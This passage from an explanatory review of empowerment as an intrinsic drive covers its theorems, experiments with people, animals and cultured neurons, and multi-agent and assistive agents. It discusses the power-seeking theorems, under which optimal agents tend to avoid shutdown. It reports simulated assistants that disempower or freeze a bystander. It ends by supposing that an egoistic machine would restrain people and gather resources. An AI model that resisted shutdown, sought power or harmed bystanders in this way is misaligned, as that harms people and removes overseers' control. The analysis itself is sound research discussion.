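The reachable set $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$ contains the occupancies of all the policies the agent could follow from $s_0$. For example, an agent might stand at a junction with four doors, where its first step must take it through one of them into a room it can never leave. With $\gamma = 0.9$, taking the first door gives an occupancy of 10% for the junction and 90% for the first room. The other three doors give similar occupancies, and the agent can reach any mixture of the four by varying the probability of choosing each door.

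Their first theorem equates potential empowerment with the radius of this set:

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \min_{q}\; \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s_0)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

An onlooker who knows where the agent starts but not what it will do has to make a single forecast $q$ of where it will end up. The agent then takes the action whose distribution of outcomes diverges most from $q$. The best forecast makes this largest divergence as small as possible, and the divergence that remains is the agent's empowerment. At the junction, the best forecast is 10% for the junction and 22.5% for each room. The outcome distribution for each door diverges from it by $0.9 \log_2 (0.9/0.225) = 1.8$ bits. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm converges to the same point, where the outcome distributions of all the actions in use diverge equally from their average.

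The centre of the reachable set is a forecast rather than a physical location. The theorem shows that a highly empowered state has a reachable set with a large radius. Ji and colleagues call such a state central because very different futures are open from there. In one of their grids, the agent needed a key from the top of a hallway to enter part of the world, so the middle of the map was not central in this sense until the agent had the key. An agent that maximised potential empowerment fetched the key and then went to the middle.

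### Time saved by choosing a skill

Empowerment also measures how much faster an agent reaches a future state if it commits to one skill. Suppose the agent makes repeated attempts from the junction, each ending at a random time. If it picks a door at random each time, 22.5% of attempts end in the first room, so it needs 4.4 attempts on average to end there. If it always takes the first door, it needs an average of 1.1.

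Let $H(s_+)$ be the number of attempts with randomly chosen skills, and $H(s_+ \mid z)$ the number with skill $z$ every time. Then

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{\mathbb{E}[H(s_+)]}{\mathbb{E}[H(s_+ \mid z)]}\right]$$

For each room, commitment cuts the number of attempts by a factor of four, or 2 bits. One attempt in ten ends at the junction whichever door the agent chose, so the average is 1.8 bits.

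Doorways can have high empowerment partly because a choice between left and right there determines which half of the world the agent will soon be in. Ji and colleagues calculated empowerment on an eight-by-eight grid divided by a wall with a narrow opening. With $\gamma = 0.95$, empowerment was highest around the opening. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it could be highest at the centres of the two halves, because an agent that looks only a couple of steps ahead gains little from a distant opening.

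### Adapting to a reward revealed later

To connect empowerment with later tasks, Ji and colleagues consider an agent that has already learned a set of skills. It then learns the reward for each state and chooses the skill with the highest expected reward. Its ability to adapt is the average result over many possible reward functions:

$$J(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\max_z\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(s_+) \mid s_0, z\big]\right]$$

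Each state's reward comes independently from a bell curve with a mean of zero. In the simplest version, all the curves have the same width. A list of rewards is then equally likely to point in any direction, so no state or combination of states is favoured in advance. Under this assumption,

$$J(s_0) \;\ge\; \frac{I(Z; S_+ \mid s_0)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.8$$

The agent's ability to adapt is therefore at least about half the mutual information, in nats, between its skills and later states. With the best possible skills, this mutual information is the agent's potential empowerment.

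The proof compares any one skill with a random mixture of all the skills. Before the agent knows the rewards, both have an expected reward of zero. Once it knows them, it can choose the better of the two, which raises its expected reward to half the average absolute difference between their rewards. The difference in reward follows a bell curve, which is wider the further the skill's occupancy is from the mixture's, so the agent gains more from skills with more distinct occupancies. The rest of the proof shows that the mutual information can be large only if these distances are large.

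The guarantee is loose. Suppose each skill always leads to its own room, and the variance of each room's reward equals the number of rooms, the scale Ji and colleagues use. With two rooms, the agent's average reward is 0.80, but the bound guarantees only 0.34. With ten rooms, the average reward is 4.87 and the guaranteed reward is 1.14.

A lower bound also does not establish that the more empowered of two states is the better one. Suppose one state has two doors that always work. Another has three doors, each leading to its intended room 80% of the time and to each of the other two rooms 10% of the time. If every room's reward has a variance of 1, the results are:

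| | Empowerment | Average reward after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Two reliable doors | 1 bit | 0.56 |
| Three unreliable doors | 0.66 bit | 0.59 |

The agent gains more from the third room than it loses from the less reliable doors, even though it has less empowerment in the world with three rooms. Ji and colleagues use a similar example in which the three doors work 77% of the time, but their result depends on giving rewards a larger variance in the three-room world. With equal variances, the two reliable doors would be slightly better, at 0.56 to 0.55.

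### Fine control and irrelevant control

In a continuous world the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose that in one state an agent can set a pointer to any of 1,024 positions within a millimetre and read each position exactly. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this gives it 9 bits of empowerment. In another state, it can choose between two rooms ten metres apart, which gives it 0.9 bit. If the reward changes by at most one point per metre, the choice of pointer position can make a difference of less than 0.001 points, while the choice of room can make a difference of up to 9 points. If the pointer could stop anywhere in that millimetre, the agent's empowerment would be unlimited, but the choice of position would still make a difference of less than 0.001 points.

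This is consistent with the earlier theorem, where each state has an independent reward, so two neighbouring positions are as likely to differ in value as two distant rooms. In physical tasks, a tiny movement usually makes little difference. Engineers can add noise to the sensor to mask tiny differences, as was done in SEE. But to choose the amount of noise, they must judge how large a difference is likely to matter, which is an assumption about future tasks.

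The guarantee can also fail in a discrete world if some rewards are more likely than others. Suppose an agent can wait in a storeroom, where it can open any of 1,024 drawers (9 bits of empowerment), or in a kitchen, where it can choose between two meals (0.9 bit). An empowerment maximiser would wait in the storeroom. But if every drawer has the same value, the choice of drawer is worth nothing, while the choice of meal is worth 0.51 points on average if each meal's value comes independently from a bell curve with a variance of 1.

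Ji and colleagues show that the general bound shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the variance of rewards in the direction where they vary least. If rewards never vary in some direction, the guarantee falls to zero. The even distribution in the positive theorem is therefore a strong assumption. Under it, "set the switch to position 37" is no less likely a task than "find food", so Belikov's switch with many settings would count as good preparation.

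*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that the information an agent's behaviour can reveal about its goal never exceeds the agent's empowerment. For instance, an agent needs at least 3 bits of empowerment to be able to achieve any one of eight incompatible goals with certainty. High empowerment is therefore necessary for success at many different goals, but it doesn't ensure success at any of them.

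An agent can control exactly the right things and still fail every time. If the wires in the box with two lights are crossed, the capacity is still 1 bit, but an agent that presses left whenever it wants the left light will always get the wrong one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated random one-step worlds, including a set designed to exclude both irrelevant control and crossed wires. They measured the agent's influence, how much its behaviour reveals about its goals, and its success at those goals. In that set, the three measures were correlated but gave the same best state only about half the time.

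### Do optimal agents keep their options open?

A well-known theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) concerns agents that already have a task, and considers the best policy under many different reward functions. As summarised in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a state's power is its average value across a wide range of rewards. $J$ is the same kind of average, limited to the skills the agent has learned, so Ji and colleagues' positive theorem connects empowerment to something close to Turner's power.

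The argument relies on symmetry. Suppose a path to the left leads to one final state, and a path to the right leads to a choice of two. Any three different rewards can be assigned to these final states in six ways. In four of them, the highest reward is on the right, so the best policy goes right. Turner and colleagues prove that in worlds with suitable symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options available. Many worlds in which an agent can be shut down have these symmetries, because shutdown leads to a single final state and staying active leaves several open.

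They guarantee this for at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the figure to three-quarters in a small example and shows that more symmetry strengthens the tendency.

Critics object that counting reward functions doesn't show which ones an agent will actually face. Although four of the six arrangements favour going right, most agents should go left if designers or evolution nearly always put the reward on the left. Oberman calls the assumed distribution of rewards the known weak point of these theorems and defines power without assuming a distribution. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that the theorems assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of separate rewards, and that they make substantial assumptions about the decisions it faces.

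Some researchers argue that advanced AI would seek power over people because power is useful for most goals. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that neither the theorems nor a leading informal argument establishes a strong enough version of that claim. Salge and colleagues' hypothesis is more modest, since it requires only that options be useful on average, but whether it holds also depends on which tasks are likely, and that question remains unanswered.

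### Testing the hypothesis

Experiments that combine empowerment with a task often give the agent both at once. Massari and colleagues, for example, rewarded their agents for the task from the start of training. With the empowerment-inspired reward added, one task with a key took about 210,000 steps to learn instead of 250,000, while another took 2.7 million instead of 2.8 million, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results show that the extra reward can speed up learning of a known task, but not whether an agent that first sought empowerment would be better prepared for a task it learned about afterwards.

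In a direct test, the agent would learn for a fixed number of steps without any task reward, then receive a task and a limited time to complete it. People who did not design the agent should choose the tasks in advance, because otherwise the designers could select sensors that suit the tasks.

To test whether empowerment prepares an agent for later tasks, the empowered agent should be compared with one trained to seek novelty and one that learns distinct skills but stays at its starting point. If the empowered agent did no better than the one that stayed in place, moving to a state with more options would have brought no benefit. The test could also include an agent trained on a sample of similar tasks. Designers who have such a sample can train for the likely tasks directly, so empowerment is most valuable when no such sample is available.

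The experimenters should also vary how evenly the tasks are spread across states. The theorems guarantee some benefit in discrete worlds when every state is equally likely to matter, but the counterexamples show that this benefit can disappear when only a few states matter. Real sets of tasks probably fall in between. Finding that empowerment helped across many sets chosen without it in mind would support the hypothesis in a form useful to engineers. If it helped only when tasks were spread almost evenly, the hypothesis would be true mainly of artificial worlds.

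## Evidence from people, animals and cultured neurons

Well-fed animals explore, and children play without being rewarded for it. Such behaviour is hard to explain if animals act only for food and other external rewards, but it fits most of the principles about equally well. A study can favour one principle only if the others predict something different in the same situation. The evidence for homeostasis goes back furthest, because physiologists have long measured how animals regulate their food intake and temperature. The evidence for the other three principles is newer. For empowerment it comes mainly from people playing games, for the free-energy principle from neurons in a dish, and for maximum occupancy from observations of restless animals.

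### A game of combining elements

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 4.7 million combinations tried by 29,493 players of the online game *Little Alchemy 2* over three weeks in 2019. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything. Players receive no external reward.

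Brändle and colleagues measured an element's empowerment by the number of other elements a player can make with it. "Human" leads to 83 and "alien" to only one. This count describes a single element, whereas the original measure describes the player's whole situation.

New players do not know these numbers, though they can guess that a human will be more useful than an alien. To imitate such guesses, the researchers trained two neural networks on parts of the game, with numerical representations of the words' meanings as inputs. One network predicted whether a pair would work and the other predicted what it would produce. The empowerment of a pair $c$ was then

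$$E(c) = p(\text{success} \mid c) \sum_e p(e \mid c)\, n(e)$$

where $n(e)$ is the number of elements that element $e$ should lead to. The main rival model assumed that players prefer elements they have rarely used. It gave each element a bonus of $\sqrt{\log T/(t_e+1)}$, where $T$ is the number of trials so far and $t_e$ is how often the player has used that element.

The researchers compared each pair a player chose with a random pair the player could have chosen. Empowerment predicted the choices better (regression coefficient 0.38) than uncertainty did (0.22). Players were also more likely to continue the game if they had recently made empowering elements, whereas recent success in itself made them more likely to stop.

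Two simpler habits explain part of the behaviour. Players tended to reuse elements they had just used, and this habit had a much larger coefficient, 1.76, partly because unsuccessful elements stay on the screen. Including it in the model left the effect of empowerment almost unchanged. The other habit is choosing pairs that seem likely to work. A failed pair cannot empower anyone, so a player who only wants to make *something* will often appear to seek empowerment. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful pairs only with successful pairs, and failures only with failures, empowerment still had an effect, but the coefficient was just 0.08. (They calculated this one from the game's true rules, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.38.)

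They also built two smaller versions of the game. In one, 97 people played with normal names and pictures. In the other, 98 people played with meaningless names and scrambled pictures, although the same combinations worked. Empowerment predicted choices in the first version, with a coefficient of 0.30, but not in the second. The effect therefore depends on what people know about the world, not just on the structure of the game. However, these players earned 10 cents for each new element, so anyone who planned ahead to earn more also had a reason to make empowering elements first.

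The study's results support empowerment over uncertainty and a short-sighted interest in success. The study did not include maximum occupancy, which would probably predict the same preference. A player with $n$ elements can try $n(n+1)/2$ pairs, so adding 83 elements to an inventory of 50 raises the number of pairs from 1,275 to 8,911. An agent that values having many actions to choose from should therefore also make the human before the alien.

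### Children and adults in an open world

The survival game *Crafter*, which the SEE agent played in a faster version, offers many more kinds of activity. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let people play it for up to 20 minutes without a goal or a visible score. They analysed the records of 24 adults and 26 children (the children's average age was nine). For each player, they calculated the entropy of the states visited, an information gain that fell as the player repeated the same actions, and empowerment.

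To measure empowerment, they applied the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to the results of the actions each player had tried, looking one step ahead, and added up the values for all states. An action a player had never tried counted as completely unpredictable, so the total reflects the control the player had discovered.

Players with higher entropy and higher empowerment unlocked more achievements, while information gain showed no such relation. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can gain a lot of information by trying actions that have no effect. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, whereas empowerment rose steadily. The researchers conclude that entropy may be a better guide early in exploration and empowerment may be better later.

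These correlations do not show what motivated the players. Empowerment increases when a player discovers a reliable way to change something, and the achievements list the meaningful changes a player can make. A skilled player will therefore score well on both empowerment and achievements, whatever the motive, and 77% of the children had already played *Minecraft*. Entropy and empowerment also rose together, so the study is not evidence for one over the other.

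Some children seem to have pursued particular targets. Among the ten children who talked to themselves often enough to analyse, those who voiced goals such as "I need meat!" more often also unlocked more achievements, with a correlation of 0.8. The sample was tiny and the analysis exploratory. A general drive could also lead a child to pursue such targets along the way.

Lidayan and colleagues compared people with agents that sought novelty, varied states or achievements, but not with any that sought empowerment. Ji and colleagues have now trained such an agent, SEE, in the same kind of world. A researcher could give people and several agents the same actions and sensors, and check which agent's order of gathering, building and fighting is most like people's.

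### Machines that make stars

Control and variety usually increase together in a game, but Yiu, Allen and colleagues separated them in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025). In their study, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults saw three machines on a screen. Each machine had three slots, and a star dropped into a slot came out large, medium or small. After watching nine results from each machine, they said which one they would keep for work (to make new things) and which one for play.

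| Machine | Size of the star that comes out | Empowerment | Children who kept it for work | Adults who kept it for work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Always the same | 0 bits | 31% | 18% |
| Matched | Depends on the slot | 1.58 bits | 49% | 75% |
| Random | Unrelated to the slot | 0 bits | 20% | 7% |

(The paper prints the last figure as 66.7%. This must be an error for 6.67%, since the adults' choices would otherwise add up to well over 100%.)

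For play, 59% of the adults still chose the matched machine, but only 31% of the children did, dividing their choices almost evenly among the three machines. Both groups chose the random machine more often for play than for work.

The choice of machine for work is weak evidence for an intrinsic drive, because anyone who expects to need a particular product should take the matched machine. Choosing for play is closer to having no task, and the principles predict different choices. The random, matched and fixed machines correspond to rooms X, Y and Z in the earlier comparison. An empowerment maximiser should take the matched machine. An active inference agent with flat preferences and a maximum occupancy agent with a positive $\beta$ should both take the random one. A maximum occupancy agent with $\beta = 0$ should be indifferent.

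The adults' choice for play therefore favours empowerment over these versions of its rivals, and is perhaps the most direct evidence for empowerment in people. But it is a single hypothetical choice made after a story about an elf whose boss wants stars, so some adults may still have been thinking about usefulness. The children's choices favour none of the principles. In other tasks, children also used the random machine more than adults did. Yiu and colleagues say this could reflect either an interest in information or noisier answers.

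In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, each machine varied both the size and the brightness of the stars, but the slots controlled only one of these. When asked to make things bigger, 73% of the children and 80% of the adults chose the machine that controlled size. The figures for brightness were 71% and 88%. This suggests that even young children can tell which feature they control, but the participants had been given a goal, so their choices do not show whether they would seek control without one.

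Infants cannot follow instructions, so their behaviour can be studied without an assigned task. Yiu and colleagues describe experiments from the 1970s in which a ribbon connected a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib. Babies as young as three months learned to kick to make the mobile move. In similar experiments, babies kept acting even when they barely looked at the result, and they smiled when their own actions produced it but not when it happened independently. In a 2023 study, babies alternated between kicking and lying still, so they saw less movement than if they had kicked continuously.

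This suggests that control itself is rewarding. But alternating is also a good way to find out how the mobile works, so the behaviour also fits an agent that seeks information. An experimenter could test whether babies keep kicking once they have nothing left to learn, as they should if they want control rather than information.

### Neurons that play *Pong*

The best-known experiment on the free-energy principle used cultured neurons. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, grew mouse and human neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simple version of the video game *Pong*. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position. Activity in some other areas of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down.

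After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same regular pulses for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the neurons received four seconds of random stimulation, and the ball then restarted in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons minimise free energy, they should change their activity to avoid the unpredictable stimulation, and so hit the ball more often.

The main experiment included 239 twenty-minute sessions with 20 cultures. Both kinds of neuron had longer rallies on average after the first five minutes. Rallies did not become longer in the control sessions, where the paddle's movements came from electrodes without cells, neurons that received no information about the game, or simulated noise. The human neurons performed worse than some of the controls at first but better than all of them later.

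A second experiment varied the feedback over 486 sessions. Rallies became significantly longer over time only with the original feedback. The neurons did less well when the researchers replaced the feedback with silence, and worse still when the ball bounced back after a miss and play continued.

These results show that feedback matters, but not that its predictability is the reason. The signal after a miss also lasted 40 times as long as the signal after a hit. Ashby's homeostat suggests another explanation, in which long stimulation disrupts the connections between neurons and a brief pulse leaves them mostly intact, so connections that produce hits tend to survive. An empowerment maximiser would also avoid misses, because nothing it did during the four-second signal would affect what it received. The experiment therefore supports learning over random activity and counts against a version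 of maximum occupancy that values unpredictable input, but it does not favour free energy over homeostasis or empowerment.

Kagan and colleagues also used the entropy of the neurons' activity as a stand-in for surprise. As they had predicted, it rose after random stimulation. But when they adjusted for the number of spikes, it was even higher after silence, although the neurons learned less from silence than from random stimulation. This seems to conflict with the idea that the amount of surprise drives learning, but the researchers warn that the entropy of the activity need not match that of the stimulation.

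Much of the criticism concerned the paper's language. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), which thirty scientists signed, describes a "widespread negative reaction from the scientific community". Kagan and colleagues had defined sentience as responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, which is much less than most people mean by the word. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones, commenting for the Science Media Centre, described the results as interesting but "simple" circuit responses.

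Takuya Isomura and colleagues, including Friston, later tested the theory's account of perception in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023). They stimulated cultured rat neurons with mixtures of signals from two hidden sources, and the neurons came to respond selectively to one source or the other. Changes in the connections between neurons reduced variational free energy, as the theory predicted. Drugs that raised or lowered the network's excitability disrupted this learning in a way that resembled a change in prior beliefs.

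This is a more exact test than *Pong* because it compares the neurons with a specific mathematical model. But the neurons could not influence the signals, so the experiment does not test how an agent chooses its actions. Empowerment and maximum occupancy therefore yield no prediction about it. Kagan and colleagues attribute earlier results of this kind to a form of Hebbian plasticity, in which connections grow stronger between neurons that are active together, so a biologist could describe the learning without mentioning free energy.

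### Variable behaviour in animals

Maximum occupancy has the least direct evidence. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) points to findings from several species. Rats prefer exploring a maze to staying in a cage with free food. Zebrafish keep moving even when every location is equally rewarding and prey is nearby. Monkeys give up some of their reward for information that they cannot use.

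All three findings are hard to explain if animals seek only food and drink, but each fits more than one other theory. For example, the maze offers a rat more places to reach, more to learn and more varied paths. The monkeys' behaviour fits a drive for information better than a drive for varied movement.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues also discuss dopamine, which neurons release in response to rewards, among other things. In mice that explored an open arena without rewards, bursts of dopamine coincided at random with movements such as rearing or running. The mouse then became more likely to repeat that movement, and its next movements became more varied. Moreno-Bote and colleagues suggest that dopamine may signal how improbable an action is, $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is the reward that a maximum occupancy agent with $\beta = 0$ receives. Supporting this reading would require evidence that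 rarer movements come with more dopamine, because any rewarding signal would increase repetition.

Variability can also have other causes. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, a 2026 paper, attributes differences in when foragers leave a food patch to randomness in their choices. Maximum occupancy also predicts random choices, so randomness alone cannot show whether an animal values variety or just chooses imprecisely. *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds* considers whether spontaneous changes in an animal's habits could benefit its lineage in a changing environment. If so, evolution could favour variable behaviour in animals with no drive towards it.

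Some animals are also idle much of the time. *Statistical mechanics of spontaneous behavior* (2026) covers 47 fruit flies, each recorded for one to eight days. The typical fly was idle 49% of the time, but only 13% of its bouts of behaviour were idle. A test of maximum occupancy would therefore have to specify whether it counts bouts or seconds. The idleness does not refute the principle, since resting can save energy for later movement.

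Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe no experiment that tests maximum occupancy against its rivals, and they list the choice between theories as an open question. They also warn that noise in the environment could make the theories hard to tell apart.

### Four chambers

Moreno-Bote and colleagues suggest separating the theories with experiments based on extreme cases, such as the dark room. Their extreme case for maximum occupancy is a giant roulette wheel with so many possible bets that the agent would never stop playing. An experimenter could build a milder version from four chambers with levers that play harmless tones. The table gives the one-step scores, in nats, for an animal that knows how each chamber works and has no preference among six tones.

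| Chamber | Empowerment | Maximum occupancy, $\beta = 0$ | Maximum occupancy, $\beta = 1$ | Active inference (a low score is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six levers, each with its own tone | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Six levers, each playing a random tone | 0 | 1.79 | 3.58 | 0 |
| Six levers, all with the same tone | 0 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Two levers, each with its own tone | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.79 |

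An empowerment maximiser prefers two levers that do different things to six that do the same thing, while a maximum occupancy agent prefers the six. Active inference predicts a preference for the chamber with random tones, and homeostasis predicts no preference. That chamber resembles the slippery ice in *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), on which an agent cannot control where it ends up.

The animals would have to be well fed. They would also have to know all the chambers already, since a newcomer might visit any of them out of curiosity. In the random chamber, each animal could hear the same sequence of tones that another animal had produced in the first chamber, so that the only difference between the two was control over the tones. Supporters of active inference would also have to state the animal's preferences beforehand, since a strong preference for one tone would change the prediction.

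## Empowerment when there is more than one agent

An animal alone in one of those chambers can learn exactly what each lever does. If a second animal pressed the same levers, the first would hear tones it had not produced, and every lever would seem less reliable. Other agents' actions are noise in an agent's channel unless it can predict them, so its empowerment depends on their behaviour as well as on its own body and surroundings.

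### Two agents in a corridor

Suppose a T-shaped corridor has a stem two cells long that ends at a junction, with a one-cell arm on either side. Agent A stands in the stem next to the junction, and agent B stands on the junction. They cannot share a cell, each senses only its own position, and B moves first.

If B always stays where it is, A can only stay or step back, and its one-step empowerment is 1 bit. If B always steps into an arm, A can also move forward, which raises its empowerment to 1.58 bits. If B tosses a coin to decide, A's empowerment is 1.17 bits. This is less than the 1.29 bits A would have on average if it could see B's decision before choosing its own, which is the mean of the other two values.

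B's position also affects its own empowerment. While A stands still, B has 1.58 bits on the junction, where it can stay or enter either arm, and 1 bit in an arm. An egoistic B, which maximises its own empowerment, therefore stays on the junction and blocks A, even though its score contains no term for A. An altruistic B, which maximises A's empowerment, steps into an arm and loses exactly as much as A gains. Both use the same formula, and the designer chooses whose channel it applies to.

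### Two pendulums and a flock

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, extend the calculation to continuous movement. As in the earlier work on a single pendulum, they treat each agent's pushes as having a linear effect on later states. In one dimension, the first agent's empowerment is then

$$\mathfrak{E}_1 = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{g_{11}P_1}{N + g_{12}P_2}\right)$$

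where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two agents' power, $N$ is the noise in the first agent's sensor, $g_{11}$ is the effect of its own pushes on its reading, and $g_{12}$ is the effect of the other agent's pushes on that reading. With $g_{11} = 4$ and the other values equal to 1, the first agent has 0.79 bit. Without the second agent it would have 1.16 bits, and with a second agent four times as powerful, 0.42 bit.

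When agents can push in several directions, each has to divide its power among those directions, and the best division depends on where the others' pushes cause the most noise. The program finds the best division for each agent in turn, given the others' current choices, and repeats this until the divisions stop changing. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could raise its own empowerment by changing only its own division. Each agent then makes the move that most increases its own empowerment or that of a chosen partner. It assumes that the others do nothing during that move, so the agents do not anticipate one another's moves.

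In the first experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum and sensed only its own angle. When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger one usually swung upright and stayed there, holding the weaker one down through the tendon. When the two were similarly strong, both could reach the top together, though each generally had less empowerment than a single dominant agent did. When one agent was altruistic, its partner reached the top in many more cases, including some where the partner was too weak to do so when both agents were egoistic.

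The second experiment used 125 agents in a Vicsek flock, a standard model in which each agent moves at constant speed and turns towards the average heading of its neighbours. Without further control, the flock soon moves in one direction and the agents' average empowerment falls, because each agent loses control of its heading to the group. Shah and colleagues let each agent steer as well, and measured its empowerment over its own heading. Egoistic agents formed a band of two streams moving in opposite directions, and their average empowerment stayed much higher.

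In a flock of 100 with one leader, all the followers maximised the leader's empowerment. They aligned with one another, giving up their own freedom of direction to increase the leader's, and the leader moved the opposite way.

The streams depend on what the agents sense. In a 2019 model by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, agents that maximised the number of different views they could reach stayed together and aligned, as animals in flocks often do. An egoistic drive to control one's heading therefore explains an aligned flock poorly, but a similar drive with different sensors might explain it better. Shah and colleagues propose fitting their models to records of real flocks and swarms.

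### Companions in a game

Video games often give the player a computer-controlled companion, which programmers usually script by hand. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, replaced the script with a weighted sum of three capacities:

$$0.5\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{player}} + 0.3\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{transfer}} + 0.2\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{companion}}$$

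The first and last terms are each character's empowerment over its own future sensor readings. The transfer term is the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to the player's sensors, which is high when the companion can affect the player. The companion is mostly altruistic but partly egoistic. It looks two actions ahead and chooses the action with the highest expected score.

In a simple dungeon game, the companion shot an enemy that was about to kill the player, even when the enemy was no threat to the companion. It followed the player through a narrow corridor, although its own empowerment was higher in the middle of the room. It stayed close but preferred positions diagonal to the player, where it would not be in the way. When enemies threatened both of them, it saved itself first if the player would only be wounded, but sacrificed itself if the player would otherwise die.

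Some of this behaviour required additions to the formula. A player with plenty of health could not die within two actions, so the companion ignored the danger. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore made a character's actions fail more often as its health fell, which lowered its empowerment gradually. The companion also tended to avoid the player, who might shoot it, so they made it disregard player actions that would probably kill it. This amounts to adding trust by hand, and they consider an assumption of this kind necessary for supportive behaviour. They chose the weights by trial and error, designed the test scenes themselves, and left the question of whether people enjoy playing with the companion to later work.

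### A replacement for the three laws

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov imagined three laws under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) points out that Asimov deliberately filled the laws with hidden conflicts and loopholes. To follow them, a robot would also have to understand words such as "harm".

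Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, propose using empowerment to specify aims similar to those of the Three Laws without relying on human language. A robot that maintains its own empowerment has a reason to protect itself, since a broken robot can do nothing. A robot that maintains a person's empowerment has a reason to prevent injury, but also to avoid locking the person in a padded room for safety. They also want the robot to respond to what people do. One could measure this by the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to what the robot senses, which is zero if the robot's behaviour and surroundings never depend on the person.

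Small demonstrations support the proposal by showing that a program can calculate these quantities and act on them. A full replacement for the laws would also need a rule for cases where the quantities conflict, such as when an order would reduce the person's options. The companion's weights are one such rule, but they came from a game.

### Help without knowing the goal

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to increase what a person could do without guessing what the person wanted. They did this by adding a measure of the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward. For example, a robot can clear someone's way without knowing their destination, but it would need to know the destination to carry them there. The researchers tested the method with real users, and believe they were the first to do so successfully with empowerment. The method did not outperform an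 assistant that already knew the goal, so its advantage lies in situations where the goal is hard to infer.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed an approximation of effective empowerment for training assistants in larger worlds, and tested it only with simulated people. They warn that raising a person's empowerment can conflict with the person's goal when pursuing that goal means giving up others. For example, someone who boards a long flight has few options until it lands, so an assistant maximising their empowerment over the next hour would have a reason to make them miss the flight.

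The method also assumes there is only one person. Myers and colleagues point out that a developer could easily change the sign so that the assistant minimises that person's empowerment instead.

### The bystander

Even an assistant rewarded for increasing its user's empowerment can harm other people. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant in grids of 25 cells with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal, which then reappeared somewhere else. Some assistants maximised the user's effective empowerment over three steps, while others inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. Neither reward included the bystander.

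Yang and colleagues say that an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total effective empowerment over an episode is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
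|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant only for the two more capable kinds of assistant. In some layouts, the assistant stood on the bystander's goal or narrowed a passage and waited in it. In one layout, the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no use for that corner.

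The assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander, perhaps because the bystander moved unpredictably in the user's path. Assistants that maximised empowerment had less reason to do this, since their calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random. The figures in the last row are hard to compare with the others, however, because a random assistant that can freeze the bystander presumably sometimes does, which would leave the bystander with less empowerment to lose.

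An egoistic machine would have a more direct reason to restrain people, because their unpredictable actions would be noise in its own channel. Like the SEE agent in its survival game, it would also have a motive to gather resources. If it also had a task, the theorems on power-seeking might apply.

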